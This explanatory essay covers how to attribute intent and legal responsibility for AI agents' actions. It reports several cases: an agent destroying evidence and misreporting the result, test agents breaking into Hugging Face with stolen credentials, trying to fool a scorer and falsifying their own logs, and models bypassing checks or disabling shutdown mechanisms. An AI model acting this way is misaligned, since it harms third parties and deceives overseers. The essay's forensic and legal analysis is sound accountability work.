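# Attributing actions to AI agents: intent, evidence and responsibility

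## What it means to attribute an action to an AI agent

Attributing an action to an AI agent means linking it to the system that performed it, to whatever caused it, and to the person or organisation responsible for it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a database, so it can take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The subject draws on criminal and civil law, digital forensics (the recovery and analysis of evidence from computers), and research into how language models behave. It drew wide attention in 2026, when several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems without being instructed to. The Los Angeles Times reported in *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation of those attacks to face an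 extremely high burden, because the agents acted autonomously and no evidence shows that anyone designed them to hack.

### One deletion, four questions

Suppose a mail-order company has 412 refund requests waiting. On Friday evening a manager tells an AI agent to clear the backlog by Monday. The agent pays or rejects 381 of the requests. It can't close the other 31 because the company's fraud team has placed a hold on each customer's record. Early on Saturday morning a command deletes those 31 customer records. This also removes the requests, so the queue is empty, and the agent's final summary reads "backlog cleared". On Monday the fraud team finds its evidence gone. The manager never mentioned deletion.

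People who ask "did the agent do it?" about a case like this usually mean several things at once. One is which system acted. The database log may record only an account name, and the company may run the refund agent, another agent that merges duplicate customers and an old clean-up script under that account. An agent can also hand parts of its job to other agents, called subagents. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a task spread over thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

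Even if the log does lead to the refund agent, what caused it to send the command is still open. Possible causes include the word "clear", the hold, the permission to delete that somebody in the IT department granted months earlier, and the model's training, if it rewarded finished tasks. If any one of these had been absent, the records might have survived. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) study how ordinary people judge such chains. They call picking out the elements that brought about the harm "cause selection", and they regard it as a critical first step towards establishing liability.

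Another question is what the agent was trying to do. It may have deleted the records to empty the queue, or it may have mistaken the delete command for one that archives. Even if the deletion had an aim, we have to specify which result the agent was aiming at, because the command had at least three: an empty queue, 31 missing customer records, and a ruined fraud inquiry. The agent could have aimed to empty the queue and deleted the records as a means of doing so, without aiming to ruin the inquiry.

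The last question is who is responsible for the loss. It could be the developer that built the model, the deployer that put the agent into service, the user who gave it the task, or the principal, meaning the company on whose behalf the agent acted. This question can be answered even if the question of what the agent was aiming at has no answer. *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, says that accountability in the United States generally falls on the people and entities behind an agent, and that a California statute now stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. A court could therefore make the mail-order company pay even if nobody had found out why the agent deleted anything.

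*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells the real case of an investor who used a coding agent from the company Replit and wrote his main constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records, fabricated four thousand fake users, and wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. This case is harder to interpret than the refund case because the agent fabricated data, and people tend to infer guilt from a cover-up. Huang argues that approving every step need not mean approving the outcome. The investor authorised a task, the agent chose the individual operations, and the damage resulted from many operations that each seemed plausible on its own.

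### How an agent comes to act

The core of an agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token (a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one) is to come next. Surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot does only this. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains that an agent also has a goal and tools, and that it uses the result of each step to choose the next.

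In the refund case, the software first assembles a text containing the deployer's standing instructions, the manager's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model continues that text. It typically writes some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that might request all open refunds. The software, not the model, runs the query on the database and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there, and the process repeats until the model writes a closing message. The action sequence is the ordered series of these steps, including the tool calls and their results.

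The agent's memory is mostly this same text. The model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed while it works, so anything it carries from one step to the next must be in the text or in saved notes that it can reload. A note saved on Tuesday that "blocked entries are usually duplicates" could influence a deletion on Saturday. The chain of thought also affects what follows, though how far it reveals the real cause of an action is disputed.

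Chance enters when the software picks a token. If the model gives token i a score z_i, the usual rule sets its probability at

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the "temperature", is a number that the operator chooses. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which engineers call sampling. With T close to zero the most probable token nearly always wins, and a higher T gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. Small probabilities add up over a long job. If an agent had a 1% chance of choosing deletion at each of forty independent steps, it would get through all forty without deleting anything in 0.99^40 of its runs, or about 67%. One run in three would end with missing records, on exactly the same instruction.

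Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for legal practitioners, also warns that models often respond differently to the same input, so a particular output may not be reproducible. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives a measured example. A model called Kimi K2 Thinking was given a simple coding task whose last step, a check, failed because of many old errors in the code. The model could fix them all or bypass the check in a way that broke its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

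An agent's behavior can vary between runs because of sampling, and also because live services may return different data the second time. Both limit what an investigator can learn by running the task again. Ten clean reruns of the refund job would not clear the agent, because an agent with a true deletion rate of 13% would produce ten clean runs in a row about a quarter of the time.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence

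Criminal lawyers have the most developed vocabulary for acting on purpose. A crime generally consists of a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, or *mens rea*. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute from the American Law Institute, distinguishes four levels of *mens rea*. Most US states use this classification, according to the ALI Adviser, one of the institute's websites, which also prints the definitions. The examples below, from the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026), all involve a customer with a glass at a crowded rooftop restaurant.

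- **Purpose.** The person's conscious object is to cause the result. The customer throws the glass at a rival fan in the street, hoping to hit him.
- **Knowledge.** The person is aware that the result is practically certain. The customer drops the glass on a crowd, sure that it will hit someone, though hitting someone is not the main goal.
- **Recklessness.** The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The customer leaves the glass on the ledge, aware that it could easily fall on somebody, and it does.
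- **Negligence.** The person should be aware of such a risk and is not. The customer leaves the glass on the ledge without a thought, where a reasonable person would have seen the danger.

Proof of a higher level also satisfies a lower one. Federal statutes in the United States do not define these terms uniformly, although federal courts sometimes look to the Code. For a few "strict liability" offences, mostly involving things like explosives and toxic substances, the actor's state of mind is irrelevant. The most important distinction for machines is that the first three levels require some awareness in the actor, whereas negligence requires none, because it compares what the actor did with what a reasonable person would have noticed.

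Nobody can observe a state of mind directly, so courts infer it from conduct. Prosecutors may use direct evidence, such as a confession, or circumstantial evidence. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit has a model jury instruction on this, headed "Inferring Required Mental State". In England and Wales, under section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*, a jury does not have to conclude that a defendant intended a result merely because it was the natural and probable consequence of what he did. The jurors must consider all the evidence and draw whatever inferences seem proper. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) go further and argue that intent in law was never simply a report on anyone's inner state, a claim with large consequences if it extends to machines.

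If a human clerk had done what the refund agent did, his state of mind would be easy enough to infer. He would have opened each of the 31 records and seen the holds, deleted only those records, and then told his manager that the backlog was gone without saying how. Most jurors would conclude that he knew what he was destroying, and some would think he meant to destroy it. They would reach these conclusions by asking what would have to be going on in the mind of a person like themselves who behaved that way.

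### Why "intended" and "accident" fit badly

The agent may have left the same trail as the clerk, but that last step is much less secure. The same conduct is compatible with many motivations, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues, and some of them may be ones that no human would have. The post reviews ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to, which looks very like self-preservation. They stopped doing so once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems. The cause was apparently confusion over which instruction came first. There is also no universally accepted definition of intention, as Ward (2024) concedes in proposing definitions for AI systems. Ward also acknowledges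 that ascribing intent to artificial agents is contentious.

"Accident" is also a poor description of the Saturday deletion. The word suggests a slip, or something that could just as easily have happened to any record in the database. But the agent deleted every record that kept the queue from being empty, and no others. Calling the deletion an accident leaves out that pattern, which is the most informative thing about it.

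There may be no person who intended what an agent did. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, observes that agents can produce results that no individual programmed or anticipated. This is hard to reconcile with tort law, which traditionally links harm to somebody's intent. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that participants in an October 2026 discussion in Washington thought liability was harder to establish when no person intended an agent's harmful act. They also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law.

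Cases like the refund deletion can be called *in-between behaviour*. Such behaviour is directed at some result rather than random, no person intended it, and it shows no clear intent to do wrong. The first condition is the easiest to test. If the agent deletes customer records when a hold blocks the job but leaves them alone when there is no hold, the deletion depends on the obstacle. People's instructions, designs and messages are evidence for or against the second condition. The third condition, which concerns the agent's own intent, causes the most difficulty.

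A sceptic could say that this merely labels ignorance, and that every such case would turn out to be a blunder or a wrong if someone looked hard enough. That is partly right, because "shows no clear intent" describes the evidence at a given moment, and evidence can improve. If the agent had noted in its reasoning that the fraud team would object and then deleted the files anyway, that would be a strong reason to move the case out of the category. So would proof that the agent had confused two commands. But some cases may never resolve. The Alignment Forum post allows that a model may lack coherent, human-like motivations, and that one part of it might drive an action while another part represents the same action as bad. There might be no answer to whether such a system meant to do what it did.

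### The AI forensic problem

Investigators almost always arrive after the event and have to work from whatever traces remain. The *AI forensic problem* is the difficulty of establishing from those traces which AI system acted, what led it to act and whether it acted on purpose. No one is recognised as having coined the phrase, but parts of the problem are several years old.

*Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) offered what it called the first working definition of AI forensics, as the tools and procedures for gathering and analysing digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. Baggili and Behzadan wanted such work to establish the sequence of events, whether malicious actions were behind the failure, who was responsible, whether anyone could have prevented it, and where it took place. The closest early statement of the problem as it is now understood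 is a paper by Johannes Schneider and Frank Breitinger, first circulated in 2020. The journal version, *Towards AI forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2023), reduces the problem to whether the AI system caused the incident, and why. It adds that the answer, as in any criminal case, may not be a plain yes or no.

*FALC* (2026), a later paper that proposes a scheme for locating evidence across an AI system's life, objects that a definition based on failure leaves out AI that worked well as a criminal's tool. The definition is also hard to apply to the refund agent, because whether it failed depends on whether one asks the fraud team or looks at the queue. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) adds a higher standard of proof than an engineer needs to fix a bug, since findings must survive challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, often when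 the investigator has only limited access to the system.

The two early papers consider different causes. Baggili and Behzadan deal with failures in general, whether they come from a badly specified objective, unrepresentative training data, a random bit-flip in memory or deliberate tampering. Schneider and Breitinger concentrate on systems that are "malicious by design", which an attacker has built or altered to do harm. Their examples include a camera drone trained to drop on a particular football player. In such cases, the motive is a person's. Nobody tampered with the refund agent, and neither paper's list of questions includes whether the system itself acted on purpose.

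## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents and what investigators could establish

In July 2026 an intruder broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intruder turned out to be a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have since investigated, each with different evidence. They agree that the agents were OpenAI's, but not entirely on what the agents were trying to achieve.

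### Five days without a suspect

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort real alarms from noise, had flagged the break-in earlier that week. Staff saw many thousands of small actions spread over short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried them out. They couldn't tell whose system it was or which language model powered it. They said the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Both possibilities suggest an outsider misusing somebody else's model. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

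According to the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, the company's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert drew OpenAI's security staff to odd behaviour by agents inside its research systems, but they did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face.

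Investigators found the connection on July 20, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its role public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted. Investigators could therefore establish whose agents these were through ordinary digital forensics, using the credentials, the account and the server name, without understanding how the model reasoned.

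Published chronologies of these weeks differ. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists OpenAI's first contact under July 16, a day earlier than OpenAI does. The Decoder dates the start of the incident to July 9, the date of the first action Hugging Face recovered but not of the break-in. OpenAI dates the start of the relevant events to July 8, when its agents reached the public internet, and the first data leak from a Hugging Face production machine to 04:38 UTC on July 11.

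By the time it disclosed the intrusion, Hugging Face had used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish a company studying an attack from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, and estimates that this did in hours what would usually take days. Its fuller timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, which the company recovered from the agents' logs on a code sandbox and grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The number of actions varied widely from day to day; noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 for July 11 and 1,135 for the day before.

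### What led the agents there

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each was given software with a known flaw and had to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR sent two staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They attributed about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

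Agents with narrow tasks and narrow instructions ended up inside another company's systems partly because many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to start looking for a way around the test. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without access to the original, found a way to reach it, copied it and earned a reward.

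This explains fairly well why such behaviour was likely, but it relies mostly on what OpenAI has said. The agreed scope of METR's investigation did not include how the behaviour arose in training. METR also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved and search the training data.

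OpenAI also had warnings. Since May, agents in training had been leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. On June 27 an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing this again, and the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. High volumes of agent activity took the store down on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. None of this suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack, but it is relevant to what people there could have foreseen.

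### The answers or the scorer

Hugging Face had to infer the agents' purpose from what they accessed. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content they opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the challenges and solutions of ExploitGym and a similar test. The natural conclusion was that the agents wanted the solutions. Fortune (2026) reported the incident that way, and OpenAI's technical report also describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

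METR had evidence that Hugging Face lacked. It read about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, including the chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out what the flags for their tasks would be, so they had little reason to steal them. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would check how each agent had obtained its flag. They wanted to make an illegitimate flag look legitimate, and hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other test runs on Hugging Face. METR believes they were mistaken because, as far as it understands, OpenAI ran no such check and an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

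METR also tried to count motives by having an AI system analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. For its analysis METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The system detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of the agents, and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. When it had to pick a primary motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or runs for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications closely, and considers the two motives hard to separate in many cases.

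The course of events supports METR's account better than the percentages, which are weak evidence on their own. The agents already had a way to produce their flags when they attacked, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution. An agent might still have wanted a genuine solution to show the scorer, but that makes little sense if it believed the task was impossible. Activity against Hugging Face also fell when the attack turned up nothing useful about the scorer, although many agents' runs ended at about the same time, which would have reduced activity anyway.

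Hugging Face's evidence fits either motive, because an agent looking for a solution and an agent checking how the scorer treated earlier solutions would open the same five datasets. An investigator with only the victim's logs could establish that the agents were looking for information about the test, but would have to guess why.

Whether the agents were looking for answers or for a way to disguise answers they already had affects how their conduct looks, because seeking a disguise means planning to deceive as well as wanting to pass. It also affects prevention. Taking solutions off the internet might have stopped agents that were looking for answers, but it would have done little about agents that already had them. Telling those agents plainly how the scorer worked might have removed their reason for going to Hugging Face at all.

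### What the agents knew

In METR's transcripts, agents often wrote that what they were doing was not part of the task, which is hard to reconcile with the heading Fortune put over its account of the motive, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and went ahead because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. METR searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of awareness, so it can't say how many of the agents had it. But it found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

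An agent can know that an action is unauthorised without wanting to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. Some transcripts fit that description. One agent could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to because of the ethical risk, though it kept using its stolen credentials. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record, but his remark does not settle what the agents intended.

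The agents tried to conceal some things. METR found that they often reasoned about how to get past automated checks but very rarely about deceiving people. Some agents learned to falsify entries in the record of their own actions, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%. All the cases it noticed were small experiments. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave METR. METR guesses that a model checking the agents' work would have used the same kind of transcript that METR received.

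### Seven hundred agents and one intent

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, although Carreira and much of the press spoke of "the agent". METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board and roughly 700 that took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

No single agent planned the attack from beginning to end. One asked on July 9 whether anybody had Hugging Face credentials, because it wanted to see a restricted dataset it had found. An agent calling itself 38148c found some credentials the next day and extracted the first data from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11. That afternoon a third agent, JAN183411, gained deeper access and became one of the main coordinators. Another agent, which had been directing hundreds of others on earlier projects,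 assigned agents to check whether Hugging Face's machines were serving the software in its test, hoping to swap in an easier version. It appeared to lose interest when they found no such link.

It is therefore unclear what an investigator should attribute intent to. The most obvious candidate is the individual run, since each had its own text and chain of thought. Motives varied between runs. A quarter of the 100 agents in METR's sample joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work, and one agent elsewhere in the transcripts recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests, for the benefit of the others. One of them had a large budget left, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

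One could instead treat the group as the actor. The agents divided up the work and had conventions for pausing or vetoing an action. These conventions sometimes worked well and sometimes hardly at all, as when an agent gave the others about forty seconds to object to a risky plan and then proceeded. The most important coordinators all stopped running early on July 12, probably because something outside the group cut them off, but the remaining agents carried on into the next day. Since the group could continue without its leaders, it had some purpose of its own. That purpose was loose, because many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting.

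The third candidate is the model. About 95% of the attackers were copies of the same one, which probably explains why so many joined so readily, with little deliberation. But investigators have to read the transcripts to establish what a particular copy was doing at a given moment, and a motive found in one transcript can't simply be assigned to the other 699.

The agents themselves had trouble telling one another apart. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, after which agents began signing their messages cryptographically. METR, however, could trace virtually any post to the run that wrote it by matching messages to transcripts.

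### Real and simulated targets

METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have improvised message boards too. It also cites an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber-security tests.

Investigators of an incident in such a test have to ask when, if ever, the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Agents in security tests are often attacking simulated targets, so a line in the chain of thought about taking over a server does not show that the agent believed the server was real. An agent that realised this only after breaking in was mistaken about the facts until then. One that realised it earlier and continued is much more like a person who acted knowingly, and if it only suspected, the nearest comparison is recklessness. In the Hugging Face transcripts, a few agents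 were explicit. One described what it had found as "a massive real HF security breach artifact", and the one that thought of emailing a dataset's owner called that person a "real researcher". These remarks are good evidence about those two runs but weaker evidence about the others.

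## The view that only people can intend what an AI agent does

Even with the agents' transcripts, METR found it hard to distinguish between the possible motives for the attack on Hugging Face. Some legal scholars think a court could decide who should be held responsible for such an intrusion without determining the agents' motives. In their view, an AI agent is a thing, though an unusually capable one, and has no intentions, so courts should look at the people who built it, deployed it and gave it a task.

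### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from a loophole. Criminal law and parts of the law on speech and copyright make liability depend on intent, so if AI agents lack intentions, a company might escape liability by giving an agent work that an employee used to do.

The two Yale professors point out that the law already has ways of dealing with people whose thoughts can't be known, and with bodies like corporations that have no single mind. One is to ascribe an intention. If someone acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain to follow, tort law treats him as if he had intended it. The other is an objective standard, under which courts compare the actor's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what he was thinking.

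Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a human defendant is liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would have courts ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program had behaved reasonably.

The presumption is a legal fiction meant to hold a human being responsible, so it does not imply that agents can intend things. Ayres and Balkin compare the people behind an AI agent to an employer, who is responsible for what employees do on the job and also for training or supervising them badly. Under their approach, someone who hosts a program for others to use would have to make it reasonably safe. They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.

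This rule would decide most of the refund case. If a clerk had carelessly destroyed the fraud team's evidence, the mail-order company would normally be liable, even if it had chosen and supervised him well. It would therefore also be liable for the agent's deletion. The court would compare the deletion with what a careful clerk would have done, and would not need to decide whether the agent deleted the evidence to empty the queue or because it had confused two commands.

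Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers a defendant's state of mind mainly to protect liberty. People who could be liable for honest mistakes would avoid saying or doing many valuable things. The US Supreme Court relied on this concern when it required proof of a culpable mental state in prosecutions for online threats. An AI program has no liberty to protect, and it does not hold back from speaking for fear of a lawsuit.

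### Defamation without a liar

Defamation is a useful test because American law requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose somebody asks a language model to list a politician's crimes, and its answer includes dates and details of crimes that never happened. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice. They compare it to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because the law expects journalists to investigate before publishing and models do not work that way.

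A court would then ask whether the model's designers took reasonable care in choosing the training material, testing the model, filtering harmful output and fixing problems as they emerged. The designers would also have to warn users about the risk of false statements, though a warning would not excuse a careless design. If one company trained the basic model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each would owe a duty that matched its role.

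The user does have intentions, so the ordinary law applies to him with some adjustments. If he writes a prompt to obtain defamatory material about a public figure, true or not, Ayres and Balkin would treat that as actual malice. If he passes on the model's output without checking it, he may have failed to take reasonable care, because a reasonable person knows that model output can include fabrications.

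One consequence is that a careless AI company could be liable to a politician where an equally careless newspaper would not be. Although fear of liability can't silence the program itself, it might lead the company to block accurate statements about politicians along with false ones, which would harm readers. Ayres and Balkin reply that speech generally gets the same protection whether the law is protecting speakers or listeners. A malicious liar, for example, is still liable even if someone wanted to hear him. But the same principle could favour the company, since it suggests that the law should allow the same margin for honest error in what readers get from a model as in what they get from a newspaper.

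Their other worked example, copyright, is also largely about money. Requiring only carelessness instead of purpose is harder to defend when the defendant may go to prison.

### Hilbert's five layers

Ayres and Balkin give a standard for judging the people behind an agent, but only a rough idea of how to divide responsibility among them. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) derives a division from how engineers build machine-learning systems. Hilbert teaches at the University of California, Davis, and discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. He starts from the fact that training can't begin until someone has specified what the system should optimise. He calls what the mathematics encodes a goal, and the human act of choosing it and standing behind it an intention, so in his terms a machine can have goals but only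 people have intentions.

He numbers the layers from 0 to 4. Layer 0 is the objective, a function that scores the system's output during training. Investors and developers choose it. If the refund agent's developer rewarded finished tasks and did not penalize destroying data, that choice belongs to layer 0.

Layer 1 is training and alignment. The developer selects the data, designs the model and refines it with feedback, often from people who rate its answers. These choices and the training objective shape what the model tends to do in any setting. Hilbert holds the developer responsible for those tendencies and for known ways the model fails.

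Layer 2 is deployment. A company, often a different one, decides what the system is for, who may use it, what standing instructions it gets and which safeguards it has. The mail-order company made such a decision when its IT department let the agent delete records. Layer 3 is the user's instruction, in this case to clear the backlog by Monday.

Layer 4 is care after deployment, which means watching for signs of failure and acting on them. Users and operators both have duties at this layer. If the agent had deleted a few held records in earlier weeks and nobody had investigated, the company would have failed at this layer, whatever it had done when it installed the system.

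For each layer, a court would ask whether the party made the choice intentionally, whether the choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how large the party's share of the responsibility should be. The more specifically a person intended the output, the more culpable they are, on the scale from purpose down to negligence.

Hilbert explains this with dice. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every face knows exactly what will come up, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the probabilities. Suppose that harm follows whenever a fair die shows the same number five times running. The chance of this in any set of five rolls is

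6 × (1/6)^5 = 1/1,296, or about 0.08%.

Hilbert's figure of 0.01% is correct for one particular number, such as five sixes. The maker did not choose any particular run, but did choose to sell a die that could produce it. A maker who gave a clear warning might shift responsibility to whoever kept rolling. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides, which the developer weighted through training. The role of chance doesn't excuse the developer, but it means we should judge the design that made the output possible rather than the particular output. Even if harm is unlikely on any one roll, it is almost certain to happen eventually if enough people roll the die.

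### Unexpected means to a human goal

Hilbert argues that if an agent finds a surprising way of serving a goal that a person gave it, this deepens the person's responsibility for having specified that goal. He therefore rejects the objection that a developer never imagined its agent would do such a thing. He relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, are useful for almost any final goal. Anyone who gives a capable agent a goal and leaves the means open should expect it to pursue some of these intermediate goals. Hilbert also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their ends.

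The appeal to Anscombe is weaker than the argument about what people should expect. She was writing about means that a person takes. The manager in the refund case wanted an empty queue, but the agent chose to empty it by deleting records. Saying that the manager intended the deletion requires treating the agent's choice as his, which is the point in dispute.

Foreseeability does not require this step. Someone who sets a goal, leaves the means open and supplies tools that can do damage has chosen to take a risk. Depending on what that person knew, this may be reckless, negligent or neither. Hilbert accepts that people are less culpable for outcomes they could not have foreseen, so his claim is best read as being about responsibility for choosing the goal, not guilt for every act that follows.

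Hilbert's main example is the attack on Hugging Face. He describes an operator that disabled safety controls and asked a model only to score well on a test. According to METR's report, however, the agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. This shifts weight from layer 3 to layer 1, because of what OpenAI's training had rewarded, and to layer 4, because staff let a run continue after an early warning. The framework can easily accommodate this correction. OpenAI also occupied every layer, so it is fairly easy to find someone to answer for the attack, even if the agents' motive is hard to establish.

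According to Hilbert, the chain of human intention would break only if a system could replace its own objective with one that did not come from any human input, and no existing system can do this. Human choices therefore lie behind everything an agent does, but it doesn't follow that anyone intended the harm, and Hilbert agrees that people rarely intend it.

### Innocent agents

The view also has an old precedent in criminal law. In the English case *Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of poison, said it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse didn't, but her five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the law treated the boy's act as the mother's own, so she was guilty of murder. According to *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide by Australia's Attorney-General's Department, the defendant must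 have the mental state the offence requires and must "procure" the other person's conduct, which means intentionally bringing it about.

*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes how the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy extended the doctrine to machines. The AI program takes the place of the innocent agent, and the programmer or user is the real perpetrator, as when an owner orders a dog to attack somebody. This works well if a user tells an agent to rob a bank. The court may not even have to decide whether the machine has a mind, because the Australian rule does not require proof that the agent was innocent. But the rule refers to the conduct of "another person", so a court would have to interpret it broadly to cover software, or treat the software as an ordinary tool.

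A guilty user can also act through an AI agent that hires innocent people. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who gets an agent to organise a terrorist attack. The agent hires people online to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space and obtain tickets to a sporting event. Each job is legal and looks harmless, so workers who know nothing of the plan are innocent agents. Krook concludes that responsibility passes from them to whoever coordinated the crime.

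Innocent agency helps much less with in-between behaviour, where nobody intended the harm. In *Michael*, the mother's plan was unexpectedly carried out by a child instead of the nurse, but it had the result she wanted. In the refund case, the manager wanted a harmless result, and the harm came from the way it was achieved. He didn't have the state of mind required for a crime of destroying records, so the doctrine can't make him guilty of one.

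### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Dogs also bite without orders, and the law has long decided who is responsible without considering what the dog intended. Weinstock and his Berkman Klein Center colleagues Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph have built a framework on this comparison, partly inspired by medieval English law. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and by their "domesticity", meaning how far a system responds to someone's control and whether there is a party responsible for it. Weinstock gives an example of each type in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

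| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot offers a discount that the airline doesn't want to honour | Fox: an agent spreads false rumours about a programmer who rejected its code |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that nobody clearly owns empties someone's crypto wallet |

Someone injured by a Pomeranian or a pit bull knows whom to sue, and the pit bull's owner is regulated more closely. Foxes and wolves have no owner to sue, which is tolerable while the damage is small. Weinstock would therefore like agents to carry a digital collar that identifies their owner. A bank's website could refuse any agent without one, and a shop might let agents browse but not buy.

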